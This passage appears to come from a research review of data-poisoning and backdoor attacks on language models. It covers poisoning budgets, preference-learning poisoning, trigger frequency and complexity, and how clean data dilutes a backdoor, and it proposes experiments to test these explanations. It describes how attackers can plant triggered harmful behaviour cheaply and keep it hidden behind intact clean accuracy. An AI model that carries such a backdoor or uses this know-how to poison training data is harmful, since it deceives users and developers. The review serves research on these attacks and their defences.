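At the old minimum the clean gradient is zero, so the total gradient is εg, where g is the gradient of the poison loss. This pushes the parameters away. Once they have moved by some amount δ, a clean gradient of about Hδ appears and pulls them back. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which measures its curvature. For small ε, training settles where the push and the pull cancel:

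Hδ + εg = 0, so δ = −ε·H⁻¹g

Because the clean loss has no slope at its minimum, it rises only through its curvature:

½·δᵀHδ = ½·ε²·gᵀH⁻¹g

The parameters move in proportion to the amount of poison, ε, but the clean loss rises in proportion to ε². A single parameter with curvature h moves by εg/h, which raises the clean loss by ε²g²/(2h). If g and h are both 1 and ε is 0.001, the parameter moves by 0.001 and the clean loss rises by 0.0000005.

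This result helps explain why an attacker needs many poisoned samples to do general damage. To raise the clean loss by 0.005 in the same example, an attacker needs an ε of 0.1. That fraction does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned samples required grows in proportion to the dataset.

A backdoor attacker only needs to move the parameters in a direction that changes the model's output on triggered inputs, which doesn't require raising the clean loss. The shift is of order ε, but it can be large where the clean loss is nearly flat. If the curvature h is 0.001 instead of 1, the same poison fraction of 0.001 moves the parameter by 1 and raises the clean loss by 0.0005. Moving it equally far in a direction with a curvature of 1 would raise the clean loss by 0.5. A trigger that never appears in clean data gives the attacker a nearly flat direction.

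The theorem assumes that the clean loss curves upward in every direction and that training runs to the end. Overparameterized networks usually have many directions with almost no curvature, and developers stop pretraining long before it reaches a minimum. Halder and colleagues therefore also analyze unfinished training near a late checkpoint. If the gradient of the poison stays roughly constant, their analysis gives a shift of about

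εg × (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

T is the training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. In a strongly curved direction, the shift approaches εg/h, which depends on the poison fraction. In a nearly flat direction, it is about εgT, and εT is proportional to the number of poisoned examples the model has trained on. So the formula switches between count and fraction as the one-weight model does, although the paper uses it to study clean loss rather than backdoors.

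### Collateral damage in pretrained language models

Halder and colleagues compared poisoned language models with clean ones of the same size, trained in the same way. The models had between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison was short chats with a fixed trigger in the user's message. The replies were random gibberish in one version and French translations of English text in the other. They measured only how much the perplexity of clean text rose, so their results show the side effects of triggered poison, not what an attack designed to do general harm would require.

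The increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a. The theorem predicts an exponent of 2, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers. They started near 1, then rose during training in larger models and fell in smaller ones.

The exponent determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. If the attacker uses a tenth as much poison, the damage falls a hundredfold with an exponent of 2, tenfold with an exponent of 1 and about threefold with an exponent of 0.5. In the largest pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Going from 1% poison to that share would reduce the damage about 6,000-fold even with an exponent of 1. That is a long extrapolation, and Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold for very small fractions.

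They explain the exponents by unfinished training. A model that stops early has not learned all of the clean task, so its clean gradient is not zero and poison can raise the clean loss in proportion to ε. The clean minimum on the training data also differs somewhat from the minimum on new data, which has a similar effect. As training time T increases, the unlearned part of the clean task shrinks as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. Apart from constants, this gives two competing terms:

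ε × T^(γ−β) and ε² × T^(2γ)

The terms are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and both are then proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)). With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the second exponent is 4/3, so a poison fraction of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 under the square law.

This account assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around a late checkpoint and that the optimizer scales each parameter's steps in a nearly fixed way from then on. It also assumes that the number of nearly flat directions follows a power law, as does the way the clean task and the poison spread across them. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found the expected pattern of flat directions. They also have to assume that their runs lasted about as long as the crossover time. They call the mechanism plausible but not established.

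A simpler explanation fits part of the data. At a fixed training time, their formula is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε², which can look like a power law over a limited range. For example, ε + 100ε² grows a thousandfold between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, exactly as a power law with an exponent of 1.5 would. But a sum of this kind with positive terms can't give an exponent below 1, so it doesn't explain the smaller models. The trigger may explain them, because once a model has learned to recognize poisoned chats, more of them may do little additional harm to its handling of ordinary text.

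The paper's exactly solvable model gives another reason why the amount of nearby clean data matters. In this model, each training example provides information about only one parameter. When every parameter has many clean examples, the poison shifts all the parameters slightly, and for a fixed strength of poison it adds squared error proportional to ε². When each parameter has only a few clean examples, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the parameter it affects. The added error is then proportional to ε, the chance of a poisoned example. This resembles the competition between poison and nearby clean examples in the memorization account.

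### Distance from the clean data

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (2023), Xian, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that in an effective attack, the new data hardly change the model's predictions on original data points far from the new data. They derived the idea from kernel models, which base each prediction on the labels of training examples and give more weight to those similar to the input. Their experiments with leading backdoor attacks on standard image datasets supported the hypothesis. In a follow-up, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), Wang, Xian and colleagues infer that a good attack should place its backdoor data far from the clean data.

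Suppose a model predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, where an example at distance d from the input gets weight e^(−d²/2). All clean examples sit at one point, and 10 poisoned examples sit together at distance d from it. The table shows the poison's share of the total weight in each prediction.

| Distance | Clean input, 100 clean examples | Triggered input, 100 clean examples | Triggered input, 10,000 clean examples |
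|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% | 8% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | above 99.9% | 99.6% |

It takes much less distance to protect clean accuracy than to keep clean data from diluting the backdoor. At a distance of 3, the attack barely changes clean predictions with either 100 or 10,000 clean examples, but the larger dataset reduces the attacker's share on triggered inputs from 90% to 8%. At a distance of 5, even a hundred times more clean data hardly affects the backdoor.

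The adaptability hypothesis concerns predictions on the original data, so it directly supports only the claim about clean accuracy. It also doesn't specify how to measure distance in a deep network. A photograph with a small patch added is very close to the original in pixels, but training can move the two far apart in the network's internal representation. In a kernel model the measure of similarity is fixed, much as in lazy training, so the model can't be used to determine how many poisoned examples are needed to separate the two images.

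### Budgets for both goals in preference learning

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested triggered and untriggered attacks within one setup, which makes the results easier to compare than when the model, data and training method all differ. Each example in their preference data contains a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

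The attacker wanted the model to give harmful responses on a wide range of topics. For the untriggered goal, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the dataset's 42,537 pairs. For the triggered goal, they also added a trigger to the prompt. They chose the pairs at random or by a score from a model they had already trained on clean data.

| Goal | Choice of pairs | Poison fraction for a clear effect | Approximate poison count |
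|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Random | 4–5% | 1,700–2,100 |
| Triggered | Selected | 0.5% | 210 |
| Untriggered | Random | 50% | 21,300 |
| Untriggered | Selected | 25% | 10,600 |

The untriggered goal required at least ten times as much poison with random pairs and about 50 times as much with selected ones. The 50% figure would be expected if the poisoned labels directly oppose the clean ones. When half of all pairs carry the wrong preference, the correct and false labels cancel out on average, and the prompt contains no cue for which ones to follow.

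The ratios are rough because Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the triggered attack by comparing a model's responses with and without the trigger, but measured the untriggered attack by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one. The thresholds are also judgments about when the effect became clear, not points at which both attacks reached the same success rate. Still, in their direct comparison on Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, triggered attacks with random pairs worked much better than untriggered attacks with selected pairs.

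When the pairs were selected, 0.5% poison roughly matched 4% random poison, though not equally on both measures. In Llama 2 7B, with a trigger and five epochs of training, GPT-4 rated harmfulness on a five-point scale at 3.42 for 0.5% selected poison, 3.43 for 4% random poison and 2.26 for 0.5% random poison. By the scores of a separate reward model trained on clean preferences, the selected poison was somewhat less effective than the 4% random poison, at 2.46 against 3.02.

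### Intact clean behavior is a poor guide to success

Clean accuracy can't distinguish a strong backdoor from a weak one, though backdoor papers often cite high clean accuracy as a sign of a successful attack. In one pair of attacks Khaddaj and colleagues compared, raising the poison fraction from 1.5% to 5% cut accuracy on triggered images from 50% to 11%, while clean accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

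Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, found the same pattern in 22 language models. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset so that a short question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic. Without the trigger, the poisoned models usually mentioned the target at a rate less than two percentage points away from a clean model's. With it, the average increase ranged from 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B, though both models behaved almost normally without it.

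One exception was Llama-2-13B, whose rate of mentioning Starbucks changed by 16 points even without the trigger. The measure also counts only mentions of the target, so it would miss other changes in quality. Both attack types in *PoisonBench* use a trigger, so its results can't show how triggered and untriggered attacks compare. Fu and colleagues also report that the effect grew log-linearly with the poison fraction. In a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples rises with the fraction, so this doesn't show which of the two matters.

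Models trained on poisoned data can even get better at their ordinary task. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the researchers used DPO to train two language models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned so that questions about AI would trigger a negative opinion of AI. The attack success rate rose in both models, but both still improved on a benchmark of ordinary preferences, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have had a reason to adopt the data.

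### When clean training works against the attack

Persistence has to be tested separately, and backdoors often do not persist. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training gradually weakened backdoors, and examples that contradicted the backdoor weakened them much faster. The faster weakening is expected from interference, since those examples contain the trigger and push its weights in the opposite direction.

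The evidence from preference learning is less clear. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests in general. They attacked the older method of learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on the preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give responses with high reward. Pathmanathan and colleagues say in one passage that this attack requires poisoning 3–4% of the data, and in another that it requires at least 4%. In their own dataset, 4% is about 1,700 pairs, far more than the few dozen examples that were enough in some fine-tuning experiments.

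Interference could be part of the reason. The clean pairs in this kind of dataset teach the model to prefer the less harmful response, and they look like the poisoned pairs except for the trigger. Tens of thousands of clean pairs therefore counteract what the poisoned pairs teach through the features both groups share. In the two-weight example, the clean pairs would repeatedly restore v, so the trigger's own weight would have to produce the poison's entire effect.

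But opposition from clean data can't be the whole explanation. In the DPO experiments, selecting which pairs to poison cut the share of poisoned data needed from about 4% to 0.5%, although the clean data and the trigger stayed essentially the same. The clean model most strongly favored the correct response in the selected pairs, so poisoning them conflicted more with the clean task than poisoning random pairs did. A strong conflict gives a poisoned example a large gradient, and if the example has a trigger, part of that gradient goes into the trigger's weights. Many randomly chosen pairs may contain two responses of similar quality, and swapping those teaches the model little about harmfulness.

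Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the high poisoning rate either. DPO has no separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage, yet it also needed 4–5% of the pairs to be poisoned when they were picked at random. Choosing the pairs carefully helped the attack on DPO but not on the older method. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the older method resists carefully chosen poison better because it learns in two stages.

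Both methods also include a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the DPO experiments, attacks worked better when this penalty was weaker. The penalty resists the backdoor in much the same way as weight decay, and would do so even if the clean data had no effect on the trigger's weights. An experiment that measures only the final attack success rate can't separate the penalty's effect from that of the clean data. A percentage from one dataset also can't show the effect of dilution, because measuring that effect would take runs with the same poison count and different amounts of clean data.

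Clarke and colleagues varied the clean data and found that closely matched clean examples strengthened the backdoor, while adding unrelated instruction data weakened it. These results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple interference account, under which the matched examples should oppose much of the poisoned examples' gradient and the unrelated data should interfere less.

In the two-weight example, the matched data would oppose v and leave w to fit the poison. Interference with features the backdoor doesn't need can therefore help an attacker. This doesn't explain why unrelated data weaken the backdoor, which may depend on parameters the toy example leaves out. One of the same models learned five backdoors, each linking a different name to a different language, so the backdoors did not displace each other.

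To predict whether clean data will erase a backdoor, researchers would therefore need to know in which parameters the clean gradients oppose the backdoor, not just the total inner product at the start of training. They could measure this by tracking clean-batch gradients along the direction in which the poison has moved the model. If interference determines how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, backdoors that clean gradients oppose more strongly along that direction should need more poisoned examples as the clean dataset grows.

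## Which explanation predicts how budgets change with scale

The table compares what the four explanations predict about the number of poisoned examples an attack needs when one training condition changes at a time. An entry is "derived" if a theorem or an explicit model implies it, "suggested" if the explanation supports it without implying it, and "silent" if the explanation makes no prediction.

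| Change | Spare capacity | Memorization | Rare feature | Low interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More clean data, same model | No change if the backdoor fits easily; proportional rise near the storage limit (derived) | Rises with the clean data near the target (derived) | No change in short runs; can rise in proportion in long ones (derived) | No change unless clean gradients oppose the backdoor (derived) |
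| Larger model, same data | Falls near the storage limit (derived); otherwise silent | Falls (suggested) | Falls if larger models learn more per example (suggested) | Falls if larger models keep tasks further apart (suggested) |
| Both grow together | Roughly flat near the storage limit (derived); otherwise silent | Silent | Flat or falling in short runs (suggested) | Flat or falling (suggested) |
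| Higher learning rate | Silent | Silent | Falls (derived) | Falls if little opposes the backdoor (derived) |
| Trigger also occurs in clean text | No backdoor without errors on clean data (derived) | Rises (suggested) | Rises in proportion (derived) | Rises (suggested) |
| Many backdoors at once | No change for each until storage runs out (suggested) | No change if the targets are far apart (suggested) | No change if the triggers are distinct (suggested) | Rises if the backdoors oppose one another (suggested) |
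| More complex behavior | No change until storage runs out (suggested) | Silent | Rises (suggested) | Silent |

A run is "short" here if it ends before weight decay or clean data can undo much of what the poison taught.

Very few of the entries in the row on larger models are derived, because only the knapsack theory of storage includes a formula for how much more a large model learns from one example than a small one does.

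### Results that favor one explanation

Several well-known results fit all four columns. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and no column predicts a clear rise in the number needed when models and data grow together. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in larger models trained on the same data, which every column allows. Graf and colleagues found similar shifts at similar poison counts in two models that differed about elevenfold in both size and data. Halder and colleagues measured damage to clean performance, which affects how well an attack stays hidden rather than how much poison it needs.

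Other results are more selective:

- A hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data barely changed the budget for GPT-3.5, which counts against a storage limit for that backdoor but not against the other explanations.
- Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the same budget 4.5-fold, which the rare-feature and low-interference explanations predict and the other two don't address.
- In *Nightshade*, the budget for a narrow target rose linearly with the amount of related clean data, as the memorization explanation predicts.
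- Unlearning a small sample of poisoned images removed the whole backdoor in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which favors a shared feature over separately memorized examples.
- Networks with 270,000 to 1.7 million parameters learned rare patterns about equally well, which counts against capacity as the main influence on the budget.
- Clarke and colleagues strengthened a backdoor by adding closely matched clean examples, which fits competition between features but not a simple account in which similar clean data always oppose the poison.

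The rare-feature explanation predicts a fixed number of poisoned examples only if we add another assumption, such as a short training run. The extra assumption is needed because Seddik and Seddik derive a fixed poison fraction even with feature learning.

### How the explanations combine and where they conflict

The explanations mostly describe different parts of one process. Capacity permits the attack, because some setting of the parameters must fit both the clean data and the poison. A lack of competing examples removes most of the opposition, and feature learning supplies the speed, because all the poisoned examples push toward the same rule. A rough formula combines them:

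poison count = (required change + clean steps × pull per step) / push per poisoned example

If the required change is 5 and each poisoned example contributes 0.05, the attacker needs 100 examples when clean steps don't pull the model back. If each clean step pulls it back by 0.00001, the attacker needs 120 examples for 100,000 clean steps and 2,100 for 10 million. Related clean data can raise the required change, while interference determines the pull. Feature learning determines how much each poisoned example contributes, which may also grow with model size. The formula is only a sketch because the real pull depends on how much of the backdoor the model has already learned.

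The memorization and rare-feature explanations conflict on whether the network stores each poisoned example separately or learns a shared feature. If it learns a shared feature, the trigger should work on new inputs soon after the network begins to fit the poisoned examples.

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that write short descriptions of code. The poisoned examples paired a trigger, a line of code that never runs, with a fixed false description. With five poisoned examples among 10,000, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time on one model after four epochs but only about 25% of the time after ten. The researchers suspect that the model came to memorize whole poisoned examples instead of the trigger. Alternatively, the poisoned examples may have produced almost no gradient once the model fitted them,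 while clean training continued to weaken the trigger. Testing the trigger on both the poisoned examples and new ones after every epoch would help distinguish these explanations.

Training loss alone can't predict how poisoning budgets change with scale. Pallakonda and colleagues found widely different success rates across four coding-agent runs whose final losses were within 0.007 of each other.

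The explanations also make conflicting predictions about clean data. If the network is near its storage limit, even unrelated text should raise the budget, because it competes for the same space. If the memorization explanation is right, only text near the target should matter. Matched clean examples without the trigger should weaken the backdoor if simple interference is right, but strengthen it if feature competition is right.

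### Separating data size from model size

In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens D grows in proportion to the number of parameters N. Suppose the budget k is

k = c × D^γ / N^δ

The exponent γ measures how strongly clean data dilute the poison, and δ measures how much more efficiently larger models learn from it. When D and N grow together, k grows as D^(γ − δ), so a constant k shows only that γ and δ are about equal. They could both be zero, so that neither data nor model size affects k, or both be 0.5, so that clean data dilute the poison but the better sample efficiency of larger models cancels the effect.

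The two cases give different budgets when a developer adds data without enlarging the model. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 22 times as much text raises the budget 4.7-fold if γ is 0.5 and leaves it unchanged if γ is zero. Souly and colleagues recognize that the effects of model size and data could cancel. They write that larger models may be easier to poison, provided that extra clean data weaken the poison at least slightly.

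The half-data and double-data runs only partly separate the two influences. At a fixed model size, the final results would not have shown a rise from 110 to 220 documents, so γ could be as high as 0.66. The overlapping training curves suggest a limit closer to 0.16.

That range matters a great deal for heavily trained small models. LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 95 times the compute-optimal amount of text. If 250 documents are enough at the compute-optimal amount, the attacker would need about 520 with γ = 0.16 and about 5,000 with γ = 0.66.

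Fine-tuning gives a tighter limit because the model stays the same. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, even if the budget rose from 50 to 90 examples as the dataset grew a hundredfold, γ would be only

ln(90/50) / ln(100) ≈ 0.13

A change in model size could not have hidden a larger effect. But these runs lasted at most 100,000 steps, and with a few hundred thousand more they might have reached the range where clean data matter.

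The code experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that something like this can happen. With 10,000 training examples, nine poisoned ones containing the fixed trigger gave a success rate above 80%. With 20 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in two of the three models on datasets of up to 300,000 examples, but only 2–3% of the time on the full dataset of 454,451. The budget of poisoned examples needed therefore rose from at most nine to more than 20 as the dataset grew 45-fold. If the budget follows a power law, the exponent γ is above about 0.21.

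This result is also evidence against a fixed fraction. At a constant fraction, nine examples in 10,000 would scale to 270 in 300,000, but 20 were enough for a substantial effect. The full run lasted about 4.5 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the longest GPT-3.5 run, so the results might disagree because in long runs success depends on the fraction of poisoned examples rather than their count. That would not fully explain the sudden drop, and chance may have contributed. When the trigger varied slightly between examples, the attack's success rate on one model fell to 10% at 250,000 examples, even though most neighboring results were above 50%.

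Experiments that vary model size on fixed data measure the other half of the confound, but they haven't yet given a value for δ. Hu and colleagues compared success rates at a fixed poison count, whereas finding δ would require measuring how many poisoned examples each model size needs to reach the same success rate. Their models also went through clean post-training, so the larger ones may have been better at retaining the backdoor rather than at learning it.

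A full grid of four model sizes, four dataset sizes, six poison counts and three random seeds would take 288 runs and settle much of this. Poison counts of about 100, 120, 144, 173, 207 and 249 would divide the current gap into steps of 20%. Some runs should use compute-optimal amounts of data and others far more. The experiment should also vary whether the additional clean text is related to the poison, and repeat some long runs without weight decay.

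If the budget stayed flat as data grew at each fixed model size, that would show that it doesn't depend on the amount of data over that range. It would also refute the storage-limit account for the tested backdoor. If the budget rose with data and fell with model size, that would show that cancellation occurs. If the budget rose in proportion to data even in short runs, that would refute the rare-feature account of the count rule. It would also refute low interference if the added text caused the rise through its gradients. The memorization explanation would be refuted for a narrow target if related text raised the budget no more than unrelated text did.

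The coding-agent runs by Pallakonda and colleagues are a start on the fine-tuning version, but they all used one model size and at most 3,181 clean examples, so they can't separate γ from δ at scale.

### When the trigger also occurs in clean data

Experiments on trigger frequency usually find that rare triggers work better. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" as triggers in film reviews, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The rarer the word, the more effective the backdoor was.

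Wang and colleagues tested this with 96 six-letter words in otherwise identical lines of code. Each word occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the samples. The correlation between frequency and attack success was negative in all three models, ranging from −0.11 to −0.40, and statistically significant in two. Even at −0.40, frequency accounted for only about 16% of the variation in success. Words that never occurred in the clean data had an above-average success rate in 17 of 18 trials.

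The effect is much weaker than the one-weight model would predict if the network relied on the chosen word alone. At these frequencies, the word occurs in roughly 10 to 100 of the 10,000 samples, compared with 10 poisoned ones. The attacker's output should then appear between 9% and 50% of the time, but in one of the networks it appeared at least 88% of the time. This is probably because the rest of the trigger line also helped the network identify poisoned samples, so clean samples containing just the word did not compete directly with them.

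DNA models show what can happen when a network relies mainly on one common part of the trigger. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained models to continue DNA sequences and poisoned them so that a short trigger would produce a fixed sequence. In one model, which has 800 million parameters and reads DNA in blocks of six letters, two of the three triggers reached high success rates with less than 1% poison, but the third never worked at any cumulative dose up to 2%.

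The failed trigger consisted of the blocks ACGCCT and ATATAT. ATATAT is the third most common block in the training data, with about 31 million natural occurrences, compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned ones. The researchers had removed the full pair from the clean data, so a network that recognized the pair would have been trained on no contradictory examples. But the network's prediction depended mostly on ATATAT. Replacing ATATAT in a clean model's input changed the prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing ACGCCT.

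The one-weight model describes this failure well. With k poisoned examples and c competing clean ones, it predicts that the attacker's output has a probability of about k/(k + c), or 0.09% here. The measured probability of the first poisoned block rose by about 0.07 percentage points, from 0.14% to 0.21%.

Yet the last blocks of the two successful triggers also had more than 200 natural occurrences for every poisoned one, and the poisoned models still gave the attacker's first block a median probability above 99%. Raw frequency therefore can't explain the whole difference. Koilakos and colleagues argue that those models also used the earlier blocks to distinguish the trigger from ordinary DNA. This is plausible, but three triggers that also differ in length and content are too few to establish a frequency threshold. The failed trigger did work in a smaller model that processes one letter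 at a time, although that model also had a different design and training set.

Hu and colleagues found that ordinary strings worked better as triggers than rare strings, contrary to the usual trend. A familiar trigger may be easier for a network to represent or retain through later training. Competition should depend on how often the trigger appears in clean data that contradict the poison, rather than on how common its words are.

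A controlled sweep could keep the trigger fixed and vary the number of clean documents in which ordinary text follows it. With 250 poisoned documents, the one-weight model predicts that the attacker's output will appear half the time when there are 250 of these clean documents and 9% of the time when there are 2,500. Near-perfect attack success with 2,500 would refute this account of competition. It would also be hard to explain by low interference, because the clean examples directly oppose the backdoor.

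Adding only parts of the trigger to clean documents would test another point on which the explanations disagree. If clean examples compete with the poison because they resemble it, these partial matches should raise the budget. If partial matches instead help the network learn which combination identifies the poison, the budget should stay the same or fall. The two sweeps should use the same amount of text so that a longer run can't explain any difference between them.

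### More complex triggers and behaviors

An attack may be complex because its trigger is hard to recognize or because the behavior the attacker wants is hard to produce. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) varied the complexity of the trigger and kept the response fixed at one short sentence. The input had to contain all k strings in a set to trigger the response, with k between 1 and 10. The training data also paired inputs containing only some of the strings with normal responses, so the model had to learn the whole combination. The number of examples needed to reduce the error to 5% grew with k.

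A longer trigger isn't necessarily more complex in this sense. In the code models, fixed triggers with six to ten added words worked better than those with one to five. With five poisoned examples, the average success rate in one model was 2.4% for the shorter triggers and 29.6% for the longer ones. The longer triggers gave the network more cues, and the clean data didn't require it to respond only when all the words were present. The partial matches in Kaneko's experiment did require this.

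Kaneko also proves a limit that connects the budget to how learnable the trigger is. If the examples' labels are the only source of information about the trigger rule during training, then successful poisoning is a way of learning that rule. An attacker therefore needs at least as many labeled examples, including those without the trigger, as the most efficient practical learner would need to learn the same rule.

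An experiment with two secret rules shows how large the difference can be. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input counted as triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it counted as triggered if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on up to 10,000 triggered examples of each rule. Accuracy is the average over triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

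| Rule | Triggered training examples | Accuracy on new inputs | Accuracy on training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 100 | 53–62% | not given |
| One secret position | 1,000 | 68–83% | not given |
| One secret position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 90–94% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 10,000 | 50–51% | 82–87% |

With the hard rule, the models memorized much of the training data but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. The 16 secret weights contain only 160 bits, so storage was not the obstacle. This is strong evidence that neither room for a backdoor nor memorization of its examples is enough, and that the trigger must also be a rule that gradient training can find.

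The evidence on complex *behaviors* is weaker. The twentyfold gap between the budgets for the "Sure" reply and the unauthorized command studied by Pallakonda and colleagues may partly reflect differences in model, trigger and training method. In the DNA experiments, the trigger paired with a repeating pattern needed more poison than the one paired with a single repeated letter. In the larger model, the first reached 80% success at a poison fraction of 0.80% and the second at about 0.55%, but the triggers differed as well as the outputs.

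How the poison is written can matter as much as the behavior it teaches. In the largest model trained by Hu and colleagues, using the ordinary-string trigger and the same command, the final success rate was 92.7% when documents stated the attacker's rule as a fact and 3.2% when example conversations demonstrated it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviors that can't be reduced to a fixed string would last as well.

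To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers could keep the trigger and training settings fixed and test four increasingly complex behaviors: one fixed word, a fixed 50-token response, translation, and a command that depends on the user's request. They should first measure how many examples the model needs to learn each behavior when it appears on every input. Subtracting that number from the number of poisoned examples the backdoor needs would estimate how many extra examples the model needs to learn when to use the behavior.

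If poisoning budgets depended on how many bits each behavior takes to store, and not on how easily training learns it, the rare-feature explanation would fail and capacity would become more plausible. If a hard-to-learn behavior needed no more poison than a fixed one-word response, the predicted rise with complexity would be wrong. If budgets rose as behaviors became harder to learn, that would be evidence against storage as the cause, because even the longest of these responses is tiny compared with the model's capacity.

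### Many backdoors and the storage limit

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models with three backdoor triggers and found that each worked about as well as it did alone. The error rate on inputs without a trigger stayed near 20%. The researchers infer that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the model, but similar success rates don't show this directly, or show whether each trigger still needs the same minimum number of poisoned examples.

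*Backdoor4Good* (2026) combined several triggers for useful purposes, such as controlling access or enforcing safety rules. Some models carried out nearly all the intended behaviors even with every trigger enabled, although the effects didn't always combine cleanly. Clarke and colleagues taught one model five backdoors at once.

None of these numbers is large enough to test the storage explanation. Even by the lowest of the earlier storage estimates, a model with 600 million parameters has room for about 47,000 backdoors. Planting that many with 250 documents each, at the average length used by Souly and colleagues, would take about 20 billion tokens, more than the 12 billion in the model's compute-optimal dataset. Poison would make up most of the training data long before the backdoors alone filled the model.

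A small model makes a better test because, by the same estimate, one million parameters have room for only about 78 backdoors. Researchers could fill increasing, measured amounts of that capacity with random text and find the budget for one backdoor at each level. They would need to keep the random text in training so the model doesn't overwrite it, and to run controls with equal amounts of easily predictable text.

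The storage account predicts that the budget will start to depend on the poison fraction near the limit, and that this will happen at a higher load in a larger model. If the budget stayed flat even at the limit, scarce storage would not explain poisoning budgets, at least for backdoors that displace less useful information. A rise well before the limit would need another cause, such as interference.

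Removing backdoors one at a time and measuring the effect on the others can help show which ones share parameters. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) did this in models trained with eight backdoors, two each for changing the language, steering sentiment, adding a fixed sentence and changing between upper and lower case. If removing one language switch also weakened the other, the two would probably share part of their mechanism. Planting such pairs together and separately could then test whether sharing lowers the budget because the backdoors reuse a feature or raises it because they conflict.

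### Measuring gradients during pretraining

Peinemann and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies a key characteristic of backdoor attacks, which is that the gradients for the backdoor are perpendicular to those for the clean task. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support from measurements inside Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained with a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal values, still classified triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. The trigger's signal ran perpendicular to the direction that normally represents language, and only the final layer treated it like an ordinary signal for French.

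This shows that a backdoor can use a separate internal path and still produce a familiar behavior. It doesn't show how much the gradients from clean data opposed that path during training, because two signals can be perpendicular in the trained model even when their gradients overlap in the parameters that produce them.

The direct test is to record gradients throughout pretraining. Researchers could add up the parameter changes due to poisoned examples to get a vector d. If g is the gradient on clean examples, a step of plain gradient descent moves the model along d in proportion to −g · d, so a positive g · d means the step undoes some of the poison's effect. The sum of g · d over the run, weighted by the learning rate, estimates the total opposition from clean data. For an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, the calculation should use the actual parameter steps instead of the raw gradients.

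Comparing triggers within the same model would keep model size and clean data constant. If backdoors that faced ten times as much opposition needed no more poison, low interference would not explain the budget. If opposition stayed near zero but the budget still grew with the dataset, the growth would need another explanation, such as weight decay or the learning-rate schedule.

The same records could test the rare-feature explanation, which predicts that gradients from different poisoned documents point in similar directions early in training, once researchers subtract what the documents share with ordinary text. If these gradients were no more alike than those from matched clean documents, but the trigger still came to work on new inputs, the explanation would be wrong about why the model learns the trigger quickly.
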